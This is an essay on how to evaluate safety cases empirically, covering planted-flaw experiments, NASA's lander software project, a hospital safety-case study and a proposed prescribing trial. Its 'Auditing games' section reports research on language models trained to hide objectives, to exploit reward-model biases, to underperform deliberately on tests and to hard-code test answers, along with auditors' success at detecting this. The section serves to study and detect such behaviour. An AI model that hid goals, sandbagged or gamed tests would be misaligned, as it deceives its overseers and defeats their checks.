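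### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a reviewer working alone has a 50 per cent chance of finding a flaw with ordinary analysis and a 70 per cent chance with a safety case. If each reviewer looks for one flaw, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, requires:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

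Here 0.6 is the average of the two chances. The experiment needs 93 reviewers in each group, or 186 altogether. If teams of three do the work, it needs 93 teams in each group, or 558 people altogether.

Planting more flaws reduces the number of reviewers needed per group. If one reviewer's results on different flaws have a correlation of 0.2, ten flaws provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent flaws. Ten flaws would then reduce the requirement to 26 reviewers, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to about 19.

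| Chance of finding a flaw rises from 50% to | Reviewers per group, one flaw each | Reviewers per group, ten flaws each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 387 | 108 |
| 70% | 93 | 26 |
| 80% | 39 | 11 |

Finding this many qualified people would be hard. The experiment on rating safety arguments had 31 master's students, and the survey on calculating confidence had 21 safety experts. At 40 hours each, 186 reviewers would need 7,440 hours, more than four years of one person's work. With ten flaws, 52 reviewers would need 2,080 hours, which a few large companies could provide together. Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies let employees volunteer for experiments, as they already let them review technical papers, and that volunteers be matched to studies through a central website or mailing list.

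Software researchers have seldom run experiments with people. Sjøberg, Hannay and colleagues examined 5,453 articles from 1993 to 2002 for *A Survey of Controlled Experiments in Software Engineering* and found that 103 (1.9 per cent) reported controlled experiments in which people performed software engineering tasks. According to *A practical guide to controlled experiments of software engineering tools* (2013), many researchers consider it too risky to test tools this way, because the result may be inconclusive or negative. The fear of an inconclusive result is reasonable, because an experiment with 20 reviewers per group, each looking for one flaw, would miss a rise in the detection rate from 50 to 70 per cent about three times in four.

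### Verifying the same software to four levels

Daniels proposed a similar experiment, but without planted flaws, in which teams would verify the same open-source software to different levels of DO-178B. He suggested using OpenSSL and CUnit, a framework for testing C programs. He would have preferred to study the service history of certified software, but doubted that industry would release the data or even had it.

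Suppose the team that starts at Level C finds 50 defects in 1,000 hours, or one every 20 hours. The additional work for Level B takes 800 hours and finds 10 more, or one every 80 hours. The work for Level A takes another 700 hours and finds 2, or one every 350 hours. Some decline in the rate is inevitable because the Level C work has already removed the easy defects. Whether the Level A work is worthwhile depends on whether either of the last two defects could bring down an aircraft.

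Planting flaws would help researchers estimate how many defects a team missed. If a team finds 62 defects in CUnit, the researchers can't tell from that count whether there were 70 or 700. Suppose they also plant 20 flaws, and the team finds 15 of them along with 60 natural defects. If the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the natural ones, the team has found roughly three quarters of both, so the software had about 80 natural defects. Instead of inventing flaws, the researchers could put back some of the repaired defects in OpenSSL's public history.

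The software also needs requirements, because verification under DO-178B checks a program against them. Open-source projects rarely have requirements in the form the standard expects, so the researchers would have to write them. If they derived the requirements from the code, they might record its errors as intended behaviour, and verification at any level would then miss those errors. Even with good requirements, the experiment would measure the software's correctness rather than its safety.

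### Testing the regulators

A safety case also depends on the person who reviews it. Critics of goal-based standards, which ask for an argument instead of prescribed activities, say a regulator would have to be a logician as well as an engineer. In *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, Holloway and Johnson (2014) find this plausible but want evidence. In *Reducing Our Ignorance*, they had called for realistic experiments on new methods before industry uses them widely.

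They would begin with a survey of American and European aviation regulators, asking about their education, their training, their daily work and their knowledge of reasoning and argument. Experiments would then test three hypotheses:

- Regulators know enough to judge whether a system complies with current standards. Holloway and Johnson think this is almost certainly true.
- Regulators do not know enough to judge which of several arguments for the same conclusion is stronger.
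- Regulators do not know enough to judge whether a safety argument is adequate if it does not rely on compliance with current standards.

Holloway and Johnson expect almost no regulators to take part. They also expect the materials to be difficult to prepare, because they must be realistic but simple enough to have right answers. Planting flaws would partly solve this second problem. If researchers remove an essential test result from a sound argument, the complete version is stronger than the altered one, however strong it was to begin with. Regulators who pick the complete version only half the time are doing no better than guessing. This would test the hypothesis about comparing arguments, which is the only one Holloway and Johnson think researchers might be able to test on people who are not regulators. It would not help with adequacy, because somebody would still have to decide how much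 evidence is enough.

The critics' claim is comparative, and none of the three hypotheses quite tests it. Regulators might do badly on safety arguments simply because they have had years of practice with DO-178B and none with arguments. In a fairer test, researchers would train two randomly chosen groups for the same time and give them the same flawed system, one with compliance documents and the other with a safety argument. If 70 per cent found the flaw in the documents and 50 per cent in the argument, the researchers would again need 93 people per group. Holloway and Johnson also accept a reviewer's point that the competence of the whole regulatory organisation matters more than that of an individual, so testing teams would be better still.

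### A lander built twice

NASA's Guidance and Control Software project let flaws arise naturally. It aimed to have several teams independently develop the same program under the aircraft software standard, then run the finished programs side by side to look for remaining faults. The software controlled the last stage of a planetary landing. Engineers had worked out its requirements from a simulation of the Viking missions to Mars.

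The Research Triangle Institute, a contractor, started the project in 1985. *An evaluation of a DO-178A software development process* describes an early phase that used DO-178A, the version of the standard before DO-178B. NASA later planned to have three teams follow DO-178B but had money for only two, called Mercury and Pluto. Each team had a programmer and a verification analyst and treated the software as Level A.

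During development, the project changed the requirements 37 times. Mercury's records contain 30 problem reports, which divide as follows:

| What led to the report | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Design reviews | 21 |
| Changes to the requirements | 4 |
| Code review | 2 |
| Writing the code | 1 |
| Tests based on the requirements | 1 |
| Tests based on the program's structure | 1 (not a real problem) |

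These figures are a poor measure of both design reviews and testing, though they seem to favour the reviews. Staff often put several problems into one report, especially during the early reviews. The programmers also had to adapt old designs to the revised requirements, which probably added design problems. Tests could find only what the reviews had missed. The tests of the program's structure are expensive and revealed no real problem in Mercury, but Mercury is only one small program.

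The project could not show whether DO-178B works, because both teams followed it. NASA also had a version written without the standard, but used it to help develop the requirements and the simulator, so it was not a fair comparison. *Framework for small-scale experiments in software engineering* (Hayhurst, 1998) reports on the project as a case study. Hayhurst had already concluded in a 1994 workshop paper, *A Study of Software Standards Used in the Avionics Industry*, that a simple case study is not an adequate way to evaluate a whole development process.

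Running programs side by side also misses some errors. The simulator flags a possible fault only when the programs disagree, so if both teams implement the same mistaken requirement, the outputs agree and nobody investigates. The 37 changes suggest that shared mistakes were a real possibility. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the researchers already know the flaws are there.

The project's most useful product may be its records. NASA kept every version of the software, so researchers can return to any stage of development, apply another technique and compare the results. It also published over 1,000 pages of documents on Pluto, of a kind that companies normally keep secret. The Federal Aviation Administration uses the project's documents in training courses, where students practise auditing them. As Hayhurst remarks, novices produced the documents, so there are plenty of flaws to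 find. An instructor could give a random half of each class an explicit safety argument along with the documents, then compare how many flaws each half found. Enough classes would provide the number of participants that is hard to recruit for a single experiment.

### Auditing games

Researchers who study language models have developed the use of planted flaws further than anyone in traditional safety engineering. A developer may report in a safety case that it searched a model for hidden goals and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a hidden goal if there was one. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and auditors who do not know what it is try to discover it.

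*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the game that Marks and colleagues (2025) ran in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this. Four other teams then investigated the model through its behaviour, internal computations and training data. Three found the hidden objective, and the only team without access to the training data failed.

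The game showed that auditors can find such an objective, but it is weak evidence about the value of the data. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, the team without access had a one in four chance of being that team. Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran another game with models that deliberately did badly on tests. Auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify them.

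People cannot play the same game twice, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an automated auditor, a language model that plans and carries out its own investigation. They produced 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The four ways combined two methods of teaching the behaviour, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and two kinds of training against confessing.

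The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses. Another language model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0 per cent. When the auditor had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two thirds of those investigations it never used the tool. A tool meant to make the audited model more honest reduced success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the model then reported faults it did not have.

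Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal a clue without helping the auditor. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that examines the model's internal computations pointed to programming competitions, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, engineers listed the Nimrod's hot duct as a hazard, but nobody followed it up properly. An experiment on safety cases should therefore record whether people act on what a safety case contains.

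The result also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The auditor's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Researchers who tested only the easiest type would have recommended tools that make little difference on the hardest.

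How much a clean audit adds to a safety case depends on the auditor's success rate. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden goal and the auditor never raises a false alarm. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of investigations of the easiest models. If the real model is like these, a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10 to 1.5 per cent. At a success rate of 22.2 per cent, it lowers the chance only to 8 per cent. Nobody knows which of the planted behaviours most resembles a goal that a model acquires by accident.

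The assumption about false alarms is generous. All 56 models had something to find, and an investigation could succeed despite nine wrong guesses. The researchers also did not remove the original model's own quirks, so a guess that counted as wrong might have been correct. The 896 investigations for each set of tools can suggest too much precision, because they covered only 14 behaviours in a single base model, and the tools might rank differently on 14 others. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have inflated the results. The more capable auditors now available may make better use of the tools.

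### From finding flaws to preventing accidents

An experiment on safety cases would have similar limits and some new ones. Students are the easiest people to recruit, but a safety case might help them more than it helps professionals, because it prompts them to ask questions that an experienced engineer asks anyway. It might also help them less, because they do not know enough about pumps to argue well. Randomly assigning students to the two groups makes the comparison fair, but the result still might not apply to professionals. Researchers could run the experiment with students first to find faults in the materials, then run the final version with professionals.

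Volunteers have little time, so the test system has to be small. This may be unfair to safety cases, whose supposed advantage is organising a large amount of evidence. A reviewer can remember everything important about a simple pump, but not the hundreds of documents behind a large safety case. But the effort of maintaining a safety case also grows with the system, and a 40-hour exercise would not reveal that.

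Researchers can plant only flaws that someone has thought of. Copying flaws from accidents helps, since engineers often failed to foresee them, but participants may recognise a famous one. A method that finds 70 per cent of known kinds of flaw might find far fewer of the kinds that nobody has imagined. *AuditBench* gives reason for this concern, because even the same behaviour was harder to find in some types of model than in others, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

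Finding a flaw also doesn't prevent accidents unless someone corrects it. Suppose a system has 100 dangerous flaws, of which ordinary analysis finds 50 and a safety case finds 70. If managers correct every flaw that engineers report, 50 flaws remain after ordinary analysis and 30 after the safety case, a reduction of 40 per cent. If they correct only 60 per cent of the reported flaws, 70 remain after ordinary analysis and 58 after the safety case, a reduction of 17 per cent. An experiment that ends when the teams hand in their lists would not measure how many flaws are corrected, or any false reassurance that a finished safety case gives managers.

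Experiments with planted flaws can also understate the benefit of a safety case. Its defenders say that engineers who begin one early make fewer mistakes, but participants in these experiments receive a design that already contains the mistakes. To test whether safety cases prevent mistakes, researchers would have to let teams build the system, as NASA did. Mercury's team of two took about 17 months to get from design to a tested program. If 26 teams per group were again enough, 52 teams of two would need nearly 150 person-years, assuming they worked full time.

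## Studying safety cases in working organisations, and why few proposed studies have been run

Few funders would pay dozens of teams to build a system from scratch. It is cheaper to follow organisations that are writing safety cases for their own use. Researchers who do this usually give up random assignment, but they can see whether anyone acts on what a safety case contains.

### Safety cases in nine hospitals

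Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, followed the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways, the sequences of care that patients go through. The attempt was part of Safer Clinical Systems, a programme that a team at Warwick University developed for British hospitals. Eight hospital sites took part from 2011 to 2014, and five of them continued until 2016 along with one new site. One site aimed to reduce prescribing errors, for example, and another aimed to make handovers between daytime and out-of-hours staff safer.

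Each clinical team had to map its pathway, look for hazards, introduce controls and write a safety case. The safety case was for the hospital's senior leaders, and no regulator would read it. The evaluators carried out 143 interviews, 15 of them with senior leaders, and read the 13 safety cases that the teams submitted. They also observed for over 850 hours, or about 94 hours per site. That is two and a half working weeks at each site, spread over several years, so they must have missed most of what went on.

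The teams did find hazards. Eleven of the safety cases gave a count, with a median of 22 hazards and a range from 5 to 99. These counts are a poor measure of success, because one team may list as five hazards what another lists as one. The interviews are more informative. One participant described learning about working practices that people had not noticed despite years at the hospital.

The work was hard, even with training and expert support. Teams had to learn how to assess risks and argue from evidence, and they struggled to decide where a pathway began and ended. One site in the second phase never produced its safety case. The paper does not report total staff hours, so readers cannot compare the hazards found with what the same hours might have achieved elsewhere.

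Staff could often fix problems such as poor communication or unclear responsibility, but they could not change staffing levels or make incompatible computer systems work together. The hospital's board could not make some of these changes either. Teams that lacked the power to remove a hazard often used training and written procedures instead, which are weaker controls.

As a result, none of the 13 safety cases made a clear claim that the pathway was safe and backed it with a strong argument. None explicitly discussed whether risks were as low as reasonably practicable. One listed 99 ways the pathway could fail and recommended a radical redesign. Another team told its board that the safety case showed its processes to be unsafe.

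Critics of safety cases would predict the opposite, since they expect the writers to talk themselves into believing that the system is safe. But these writers were not seeking a licence, and some hoped that alarming their leaders would bring in money. A manufacturer waiting for approval has an incentive to conclude that its system is safe, so the study does little to rule out confirmation bias in industry.

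Senior leaders disagreed about what to do with the documents. Some said an unsafe pathway would always get priority. Others thought the hospital's existing risk register served much the same purpose. One said hazards that have already hurt a patient tend to come first, and compared hospitals to councils that install a pedestrian crossing only after someone has died. Another feared that a safety case would draw money to one well-documented pathway while worse problems elsewhere went unnoticed.

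The study therefore tests some steps in the supposed chain from writing a safety case to preventing harm, but not all of them.

| Step | Evidence from the nine sites |
|---|---|
| Staff who write a safety case learn about hazards | Good, but no comparison with another method that took as long |
| They tell people who have the power to act | Good for some sites, where teams took their findings to the board |
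| Those people act | Mixed, because some hazards were beyond the board's control |
| The new controls work | Weak, since some claimed improvements failed statistical checks |
| Patients suffer less harm | None |

Liberati and colleagues say that problems with the process and outcome data limited their ability to assess any effect on safety. Better data would not have been enough, because the sites worked on different pathways with different outcomes, from readmissions to prescribing errors, and the evaluation had no comparison group of hospitals outside the programme. The teams also received training and advice, which might have helped them even if they had never written a safety case.

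The Health Foundation funded both the programme and its evaluation. This makes the critical findings more credible, because a funder usually wants to hear that its programme worked.

### How a case study can favour one theory over another

Habli and colleagues prefer experiments, but they consider case studies more feasible and think researchers use case studies too little. A process theory is an account of how a method leads step by step to less harm. A case study can test such a theory if a rival theory predicts something different at a step that researchers can observe.

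The hospital study suggests two such theories. The first is that boards leave hazards alone because they do not know about them, so a clear safety case gets the hazards fixed. The second is that boards know roughly what is wrong but lack the money or power to change it. Suppose the first theory predicts that boards will fix 70 per cent of the hazards reported to them in safety cases, and the second predicts 20 per cent. If researchers follow ten hazards and the boards fix two, the probability of that result is 0.14 per cent under the first theory and 30 per cent under the second, so it favours the second by about 200 to 1.

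That figure assumes ten independent decisions. If a single board refused to act on most of the hazards at one meeting because it had no money that year, the refusals together are closer to one piece of evidence, which favours the second theory by only 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. Researchers therefore learn more from studying one hazard in each of ten hospitals than from studying ten hazards in the same hospital.

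Dates also help show whether a safety case changed a design. If the minutes of a design meeting record a change in March and the safety case first mentions the hazard in June, the safety case did not cause the change. Interviews alone may not reveal this, because people tend to remember events in an order that makes sense. Researchers should collect dated drafts and minutes during the project.

In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) propose a research programme along these lines. They want researchers to watch safety work directly, because what people do differs from what the rules require, what organisations write down and what workers describe in interviews. For a safety case, researchers would sit in the room while engineers decide which doubts to record, then follow the document to see who reads it.

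They also separate case studies from worked examples. In a case study, practitioners do work that would have happened anyway, and researchers try not to influence it. In a worked example, researchers apply a method to a problem they have chosen, usually a small and well-understood one. The collider study is a worked example by this definition, since the researchers wrote the assurance case themselves. Rae and colleagues complain that safety journals are full of worked examples labelled as case studies. They describe two decades of academic discussion of safety cases as "a wealth of elaboration, and a near-total absence of evaluation".

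Much of this programme would be cheap. A company can collect data about its own work without anyone's permission, and it could start by recording each time a safety case changed a decision. But observation has weaknesses that the manifesto hardly discusses. Engineers may challenge each other more when an outsider is taking notes, and an observer who sees a hazard fixed cannot tell whether another method would have revealed it sooner.

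Rae and colleagues accept that researchers can measure whether a mechanism operates, but doubt that they can directly evaluate whether it improves safety. They are probably right about platform explosions, but they are too pessimistic about hospitals, where patients suffer harm often enough for researchers to measure it.

### Plans for testing software standards

The most organised attempt to plan such evaluations was the workshop on software safety standards that Graydon and Holloway held in May 2014. People from universities, industry and regulators discussed what it means for a standard to "work" and four strategies for finding out whether one does.

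| Strategy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the effect | Compare the dangerous defects that emerge after release in software built to different standards | Other differences between the projects may explain the result |
| Assess the parts | Test each required technique in a separate experiment | Techniques may work only in combination |
| Test necessary conditions | Check whether assessors interpret a requirement in the same way | A failure reveals a problem, but success does not show that the standard works |
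| Look at past problems | See whether a known kind of failure becomes rarer after a new rule | The rule may cause new problems, and new systems may fail in new ways |

Researchers could pursue these strategies with historical records, surveys or experiments on people. Graydon and Holloway think researchers will need a mixture, just as software developers test single units, then groups of units, then the whole system, because each kind of test makes up for a weakness in the others.

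Several proposed studies aimed to test conditions necessary for assurance methods to be effective. McDermid wanted to know whether the higher levels of a standard remove more uncertainty than the lower ones. Holloway and Johnson wanted to know whether regulators can judge safety arguments. Rushby and his co-authors wanted to check their theory of how confidence that software is fault-free justifies certifying it. Daniels instead proposed to measure an effect, the defects found at each level of DO-178B.

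Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, suggested trying to prove that software which conforms to a standard is correct. She did not claim that this was possible, and for DO-178B it is not. Daniels points out that even software at the highest level has defects, and one conforming program with a defect is a counterexample. Trying it could still be useful, because anyone attempting the proof has to state which assumption fails.

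Fusani and Lami (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, doubted whether assessors can even establish conformance reliably. They assess companies themselves and had seen evaluators interpret the same standard differently. They also described engineers who wrote the required documents after doing the work, to show to inspectors, instead of using them in the work. Researchers could test whether assessors disagree by giving several of them the same project file and comparing their verdicts.

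#### Why does formalising requirements find errors?

The most carefully worked-out experiment came from Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*. Many standards encourage developers to rewrite requirements in a more formal notation, and case studies show that errors come to light when they do. But the formal notation may not be the reason. Habli and Rae list five possible explanations:

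- The new notation is more precise.
- Any rewriting exposes errors, whatever the notation.
- The people who use formal methods are unusually good at spotting errors.
- They spend more time on the requirements.
- They use software tools that find errors automatically.

The explanations matter because they lead to different advice. If time makes the difference, a company could skip the expensive notation and give its reviewers another week instead.

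In the proposed experiment, participants would rewrite a set of requirements and report the problems they found, while researchers varied all five factors. Two settings for each factor give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Every participant contributes to all five comparisons, so the experiment need not be huge. With three people per combination, there would be 96 participants, and each factor would be tested by comparing 48 of them with the other 48. The design is weakest on expertise, because researchers cannot assign it at random, and experts may also differ from novices in motivation or in the time they are willing to spend.

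Habli and Rae propose recruiting a believer in each explanation and having them all agree beforehand that the test is fair. This would also suit a study of safety cases, where supporters and critics could otherwise dismiss an unwelcome result by saying the test was badly designed.

Even if testing a standard's practices separately gave clear results, it would miss any benefit that comes from the practices supporting each other, or from having a fixed set of practices, whatever they are.

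### What became of the proposals

Evidence on whether the proposed studies were run is indirect. The papers from 2014 and 2015 describe only plans. Rae later wrote about the lack of evidence in safety engineering in the 2020 manifesto, as did Habli in the 2021 paper with Alexander and Hawkins. Neither paper reports a result from their own experiment or from any other study proposed at the workshop, although a result would have been worth mentioning in both. Probably few of the studies were run as planned, and possibly none were. A company may have tried one privately, or a student project may have attracted no attention.

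The organisers did related work in 2016, when they examined formulas for calculating confidence. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) fits the strategy of assessing the parts, and it cites several earlier experiments, including a replicated comparison of two techniques. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues studied practitioners' views in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). So small experiments and studies of opinion are feasible, but studies that compare whole methods or follow systems into service are missing.

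### Why so few studies have been run

#### Duplicated work is expensive

Habli and colleagues doubt, with good reason, that senior managers would pay to develop the same system twice. The Nimrod safety case cost over £400,000. At that price, an additional safety case for each of 20 projects would cost more than £8 million before anyone had measured an outcome. Cost is a weaker reason for not studying staged introductions, in which each organisation does the work once and only the starting date varies.

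#### Mandates remove the comparison group

Once a safety case is compulsory, a company cannot lawfully leave it out for a study. Rae and colleagues report a common complaint among practitioners: "I would like to improve safety, but then I would be non-compliant". They argue that rules which go beyond the evidence restrict researchers as well as companies, but they do not measure how often this has stopped a study. Regulators also enforce some mandates better than others. In the NHS example, a rule existed for years while most products lacked the documents it required.

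#### Results take longer than a grant

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), a study based partly on interviews with 18 experts, did not attempt to evaluate a new standard because that "might be a 10-year agenda". This is a passing remark, but the timetable is realistic. The logic model for airborne software requires five years of operation after development ends, so a three-year grant would be too short. Even in the hospital study, the paper on the safety cases appeared in September 2023, more than seven years after the last interviews in June 2016.

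#### Firms risk disclosure

Fusani and Lami provide the most direct evidence of this. They list problems they met as assessors, such as an important European train project that failed with a serious financial loss, partly because the railway software standard gave too little guidance on management. They do not name the project, citing non-disclosure agreements, so readers cannot check whether the standard was to blame. Hospitals also worry about disclosure. One senior leader in the NHS programme feared what would happen if the media got hold of a safety case.

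No confidentiality agreement would help if, as Daniels suspects, some of the service records do not exist.

#### Researchers have worked on notations and tools

Habli and colleagues sort two decades of research on safety cases into nine themes, including notations, automation, formal logic and the calculation of confidence. None of these themes covers whether safety cases make systems safer. Researchers were already discussing two of the themes, automation and formal logic, in detail in 1995, and a project on calculating confidence had reported by 1999.

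Rae and colleagues blame academic incentives. Doctoral students have to make a novel contribution, and examiners recognise a new method more readily than a new observation. They say this has led to thousands of theses that each propose another way to analyse hazards, in the hope that industry will adopt it. Nobody seems to have compared spending on tools with spending on evaluation, but the list of themes leaves little doubt that tools received more.

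Safety analyses are also hard to score. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) observes that a safety analysis rarely has a single correct answer, whereas a program either passes its tests or fails them. Researchers can get around this in small experiments by planting flaws, but real projects have no list of correct answers to score against.

Secrecy, mandates and rare accidents explain why nobody has compared whole industries, but not why the smaller proposed experiments were apparently never run. Daniels would have used software that anyone can download, and Habli and Rae were willing to start with students, so neither experiment needed a company's records, a regulator's permission or years of operation. The most plausible explanation is that these experiments would have taken a lot of work and brought researchers little reward.

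### Can sound reasoning replace a trial?

Some people would answer that safety cases do not need a trial. Habli and colleagues themselves see plenty of good reasons, other than systematic evidence, to expect safety cases to help. They cite Greenhalgh's 2020 article on the need for critical reflection, as well as data, in judging whether face coverings slow the spread of COVID-19. Daniels quotes Rushby's similar view that DO-178B probably works because its prescriptions are sound and based on experience.

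This argument is convincing for some practices. If engineers test one version of a program and install another, the test results may not apply to the version in use, so a standard should require developers to keep track of versions. It would be silly to demand an experiment first, because the reasoning has only one step and the precaution is cheap.

The reasoning for a whole method has more steps. A safety case prevents harm only if the team finds the hazard, describes it clearly and gets it to someone with authority, who then pays for a fix that works. If each of these five steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all five succeed for 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the hazards. That would still be a benefit, but we can't tell from the argument alone whether the true figure for any step is 80 per cent or 30 per cent. At 30 per cent for every step, all five would succeed for only about 1 hazard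 in 400. Graydon and Holloway add that a standard might deal with every condition known to be necessary and still fail because of one that nobody has thought of.

The hospital programme is a fair test of such reasoning. Its designers expected structured analysis to expose hazards, and it did. They also expected the teams to reduce the risks and show that they had done so. That part of the plan failed because the people who found the worst hazards did not have the power to remove them. The teams still had to write safety cases that ended with a claim of safety.

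There are also good arguments against safety cases. The concern that writing one encourages confirmation bias is as plausible as the hope that it exposes gaps. Others argue that the money would be better spent on detailed standards for each industry. With good arguments on both sides, someone has to measure which effect is larger.

A good safety record under a standard does not show how much of the safety is due to the standard and how much to the care of the developers who follow it. Supporters of standards often also cite such records as evidence, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) does when it credits DO-178 with an "extraordinary safety record".

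Face coverings are also a poor comparison, because a mask is cheap and waiting for better evidence in 2020 could have led to deaths. A safety case can cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, and Britain's nuclear industry has required them since 1965. Good reasons are enough to justify trying safety cases somewhere new, but not leaving them unevaluated for sixty years, particularly when a regulator can introduce a method in stages and compare results with and without it.

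### A protocol for electronic prescribing

Hospital software is a good place to study safety cases, because harm is more frequent than in aviation and many products in use have no documented safety assurance. The plan below concerns electronic prescribing, which has clearer limits than a whole clinical pathway. The figures for harm are invented, and data from a pilot study would have to replace them.

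#### The question

*In hospitals whose electronic prescribing system has no safety case, does writing and maintaining one reduce harm by at least 25 per cent, compared with spending the same hours on testing the system and following up incident reports?*

Here "harm" means an injury to a patient that the system, or the way staff used it, helped cause. This would include injuries caused partly by doses that the system fills in automatically, or by doctors ignoring warnings because there are too many.

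#### Staged introduction

Forty hospitals each receive a half-time safety engineer for two years. In 20 of them, chosen by lot, the engineer starts a safety case with the staff at once. In the other 20, the engineer spends the same hours on testing and incident reports, and begins a safety case after two years. The same outside reviewer visits every hospital, since otherwise the visits might explain any difference. All 40 boards promise to answer within a month when the engineer reports a serious hazard, because the earlier programme showed how easily hazards stall at that point.

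The engineers' time comes to 40 person-years. That is a lot for a research grant, but NHS standards already require safety cases for such systems, so hospitals are supposed to be doing this work anyway. Because of that requirement, the NHS would have to approve the timetable. It could reasonably do so if there are too few trained engineers to start everywhere at once.

Hospitals share suppliers, so a safety case in one hospital may lead a supplier to correct its software for every customer. The waiting hospitals then benefit too, and the study will understate the effect of safety cases. The researchers should record who first reported each fault that a supplier corrects, and report those corrections separately.

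#### Outcomes

The main outcome is measured from patients' records, because a safety case may change how often staff report incidents. Reviewers who do not know which group a hospital is in read the records of a random sample of admissions from months 7 to 24, which gives the engineers the first six months to write the safety cases.

Suppose 20 in every 1,000 admissions involve such harm without a safety case, and 15 with one. If all hospitals were otherwise alike, the researchers would need about 11,000 records per group. But hospitals differ, and if their underlying rates of harm vary with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the average, they would need about 1,000 records from each hospital, or 20,000 per group. If only 5 in 1,000 admissions involve harm, they would need 4,000 from each hospital.

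At 15 minutes each, reviewing 40,000 records would take 10,000 hours. A computer search could first pick out records with signs of harm, such as a drug given to reverse an overdose. The search would miss some cases, so the sample would have to be larger, and the researchers should check that the search misses the same share of cases in both groups.

Three further measures would help to explain the result:

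- **Hazards fixed.** Researchers record how many serious hazards each hospital finds, how many it removes within six months, and how many it deals with only by training.
- **Hazards missed.** Engineers in both groups examine a test copy of the system that contains planted flaws.
- **Harm elsewhere.** Researchers count serious medication injuries that have nothing to do with the prescribing system, in case the safety case draws attention away from other dangers.

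Observers also spend time in six of the hospitals, three from each group, to see what the engineers and boards actually do.

#### Access terms

Hospitals and suppliers sign the terms before anyone draws lots, so that neither can withdraw on learning which group it is in:

- Researchers receive every dated draft of the safety case, along with the test reports and the minutes of meetings where people discuss hazards.
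- A university holds these files securely and publishes results without naming hospitals or products.
- Hospitals and suppliers get 30 days to correct factual errors, but cannot block publication.
- Anyone who finds an immediate danger to patients reports it to the hospital and the supplier at once, even if this weakens the comparison.

The researchers must not promise complete secrecy. Lawyers should check beforehand whether a court or a freedom of information request could force the release of the files, and tell the hospitals what they find.

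#### A result that would count against safety cases

Before the study starts, a supporter and a critic of safety cases agree in writing that the comparison is fair and that the claim fails if the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes a 25 per cent reduction in harm. The study is large enough to exclude a reduction of that size. If both groups had the same rate of harm, the interval would run from about a 17 per cent reduction to a 20 per cent increase. The supporter would then have to accept that, in hospitals like these, a safety case does not lead to 25 per cent less harm than spending the same hours on testing and incident work.

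An interval that included both zero and 25 per cent would support neither side, but the other measures would still be useful. If the hospitals with safety cases had found more hazards than the other hospitals but had not removed more, the next study should change who has the power and money to act on a safety case, without changing the document itself.
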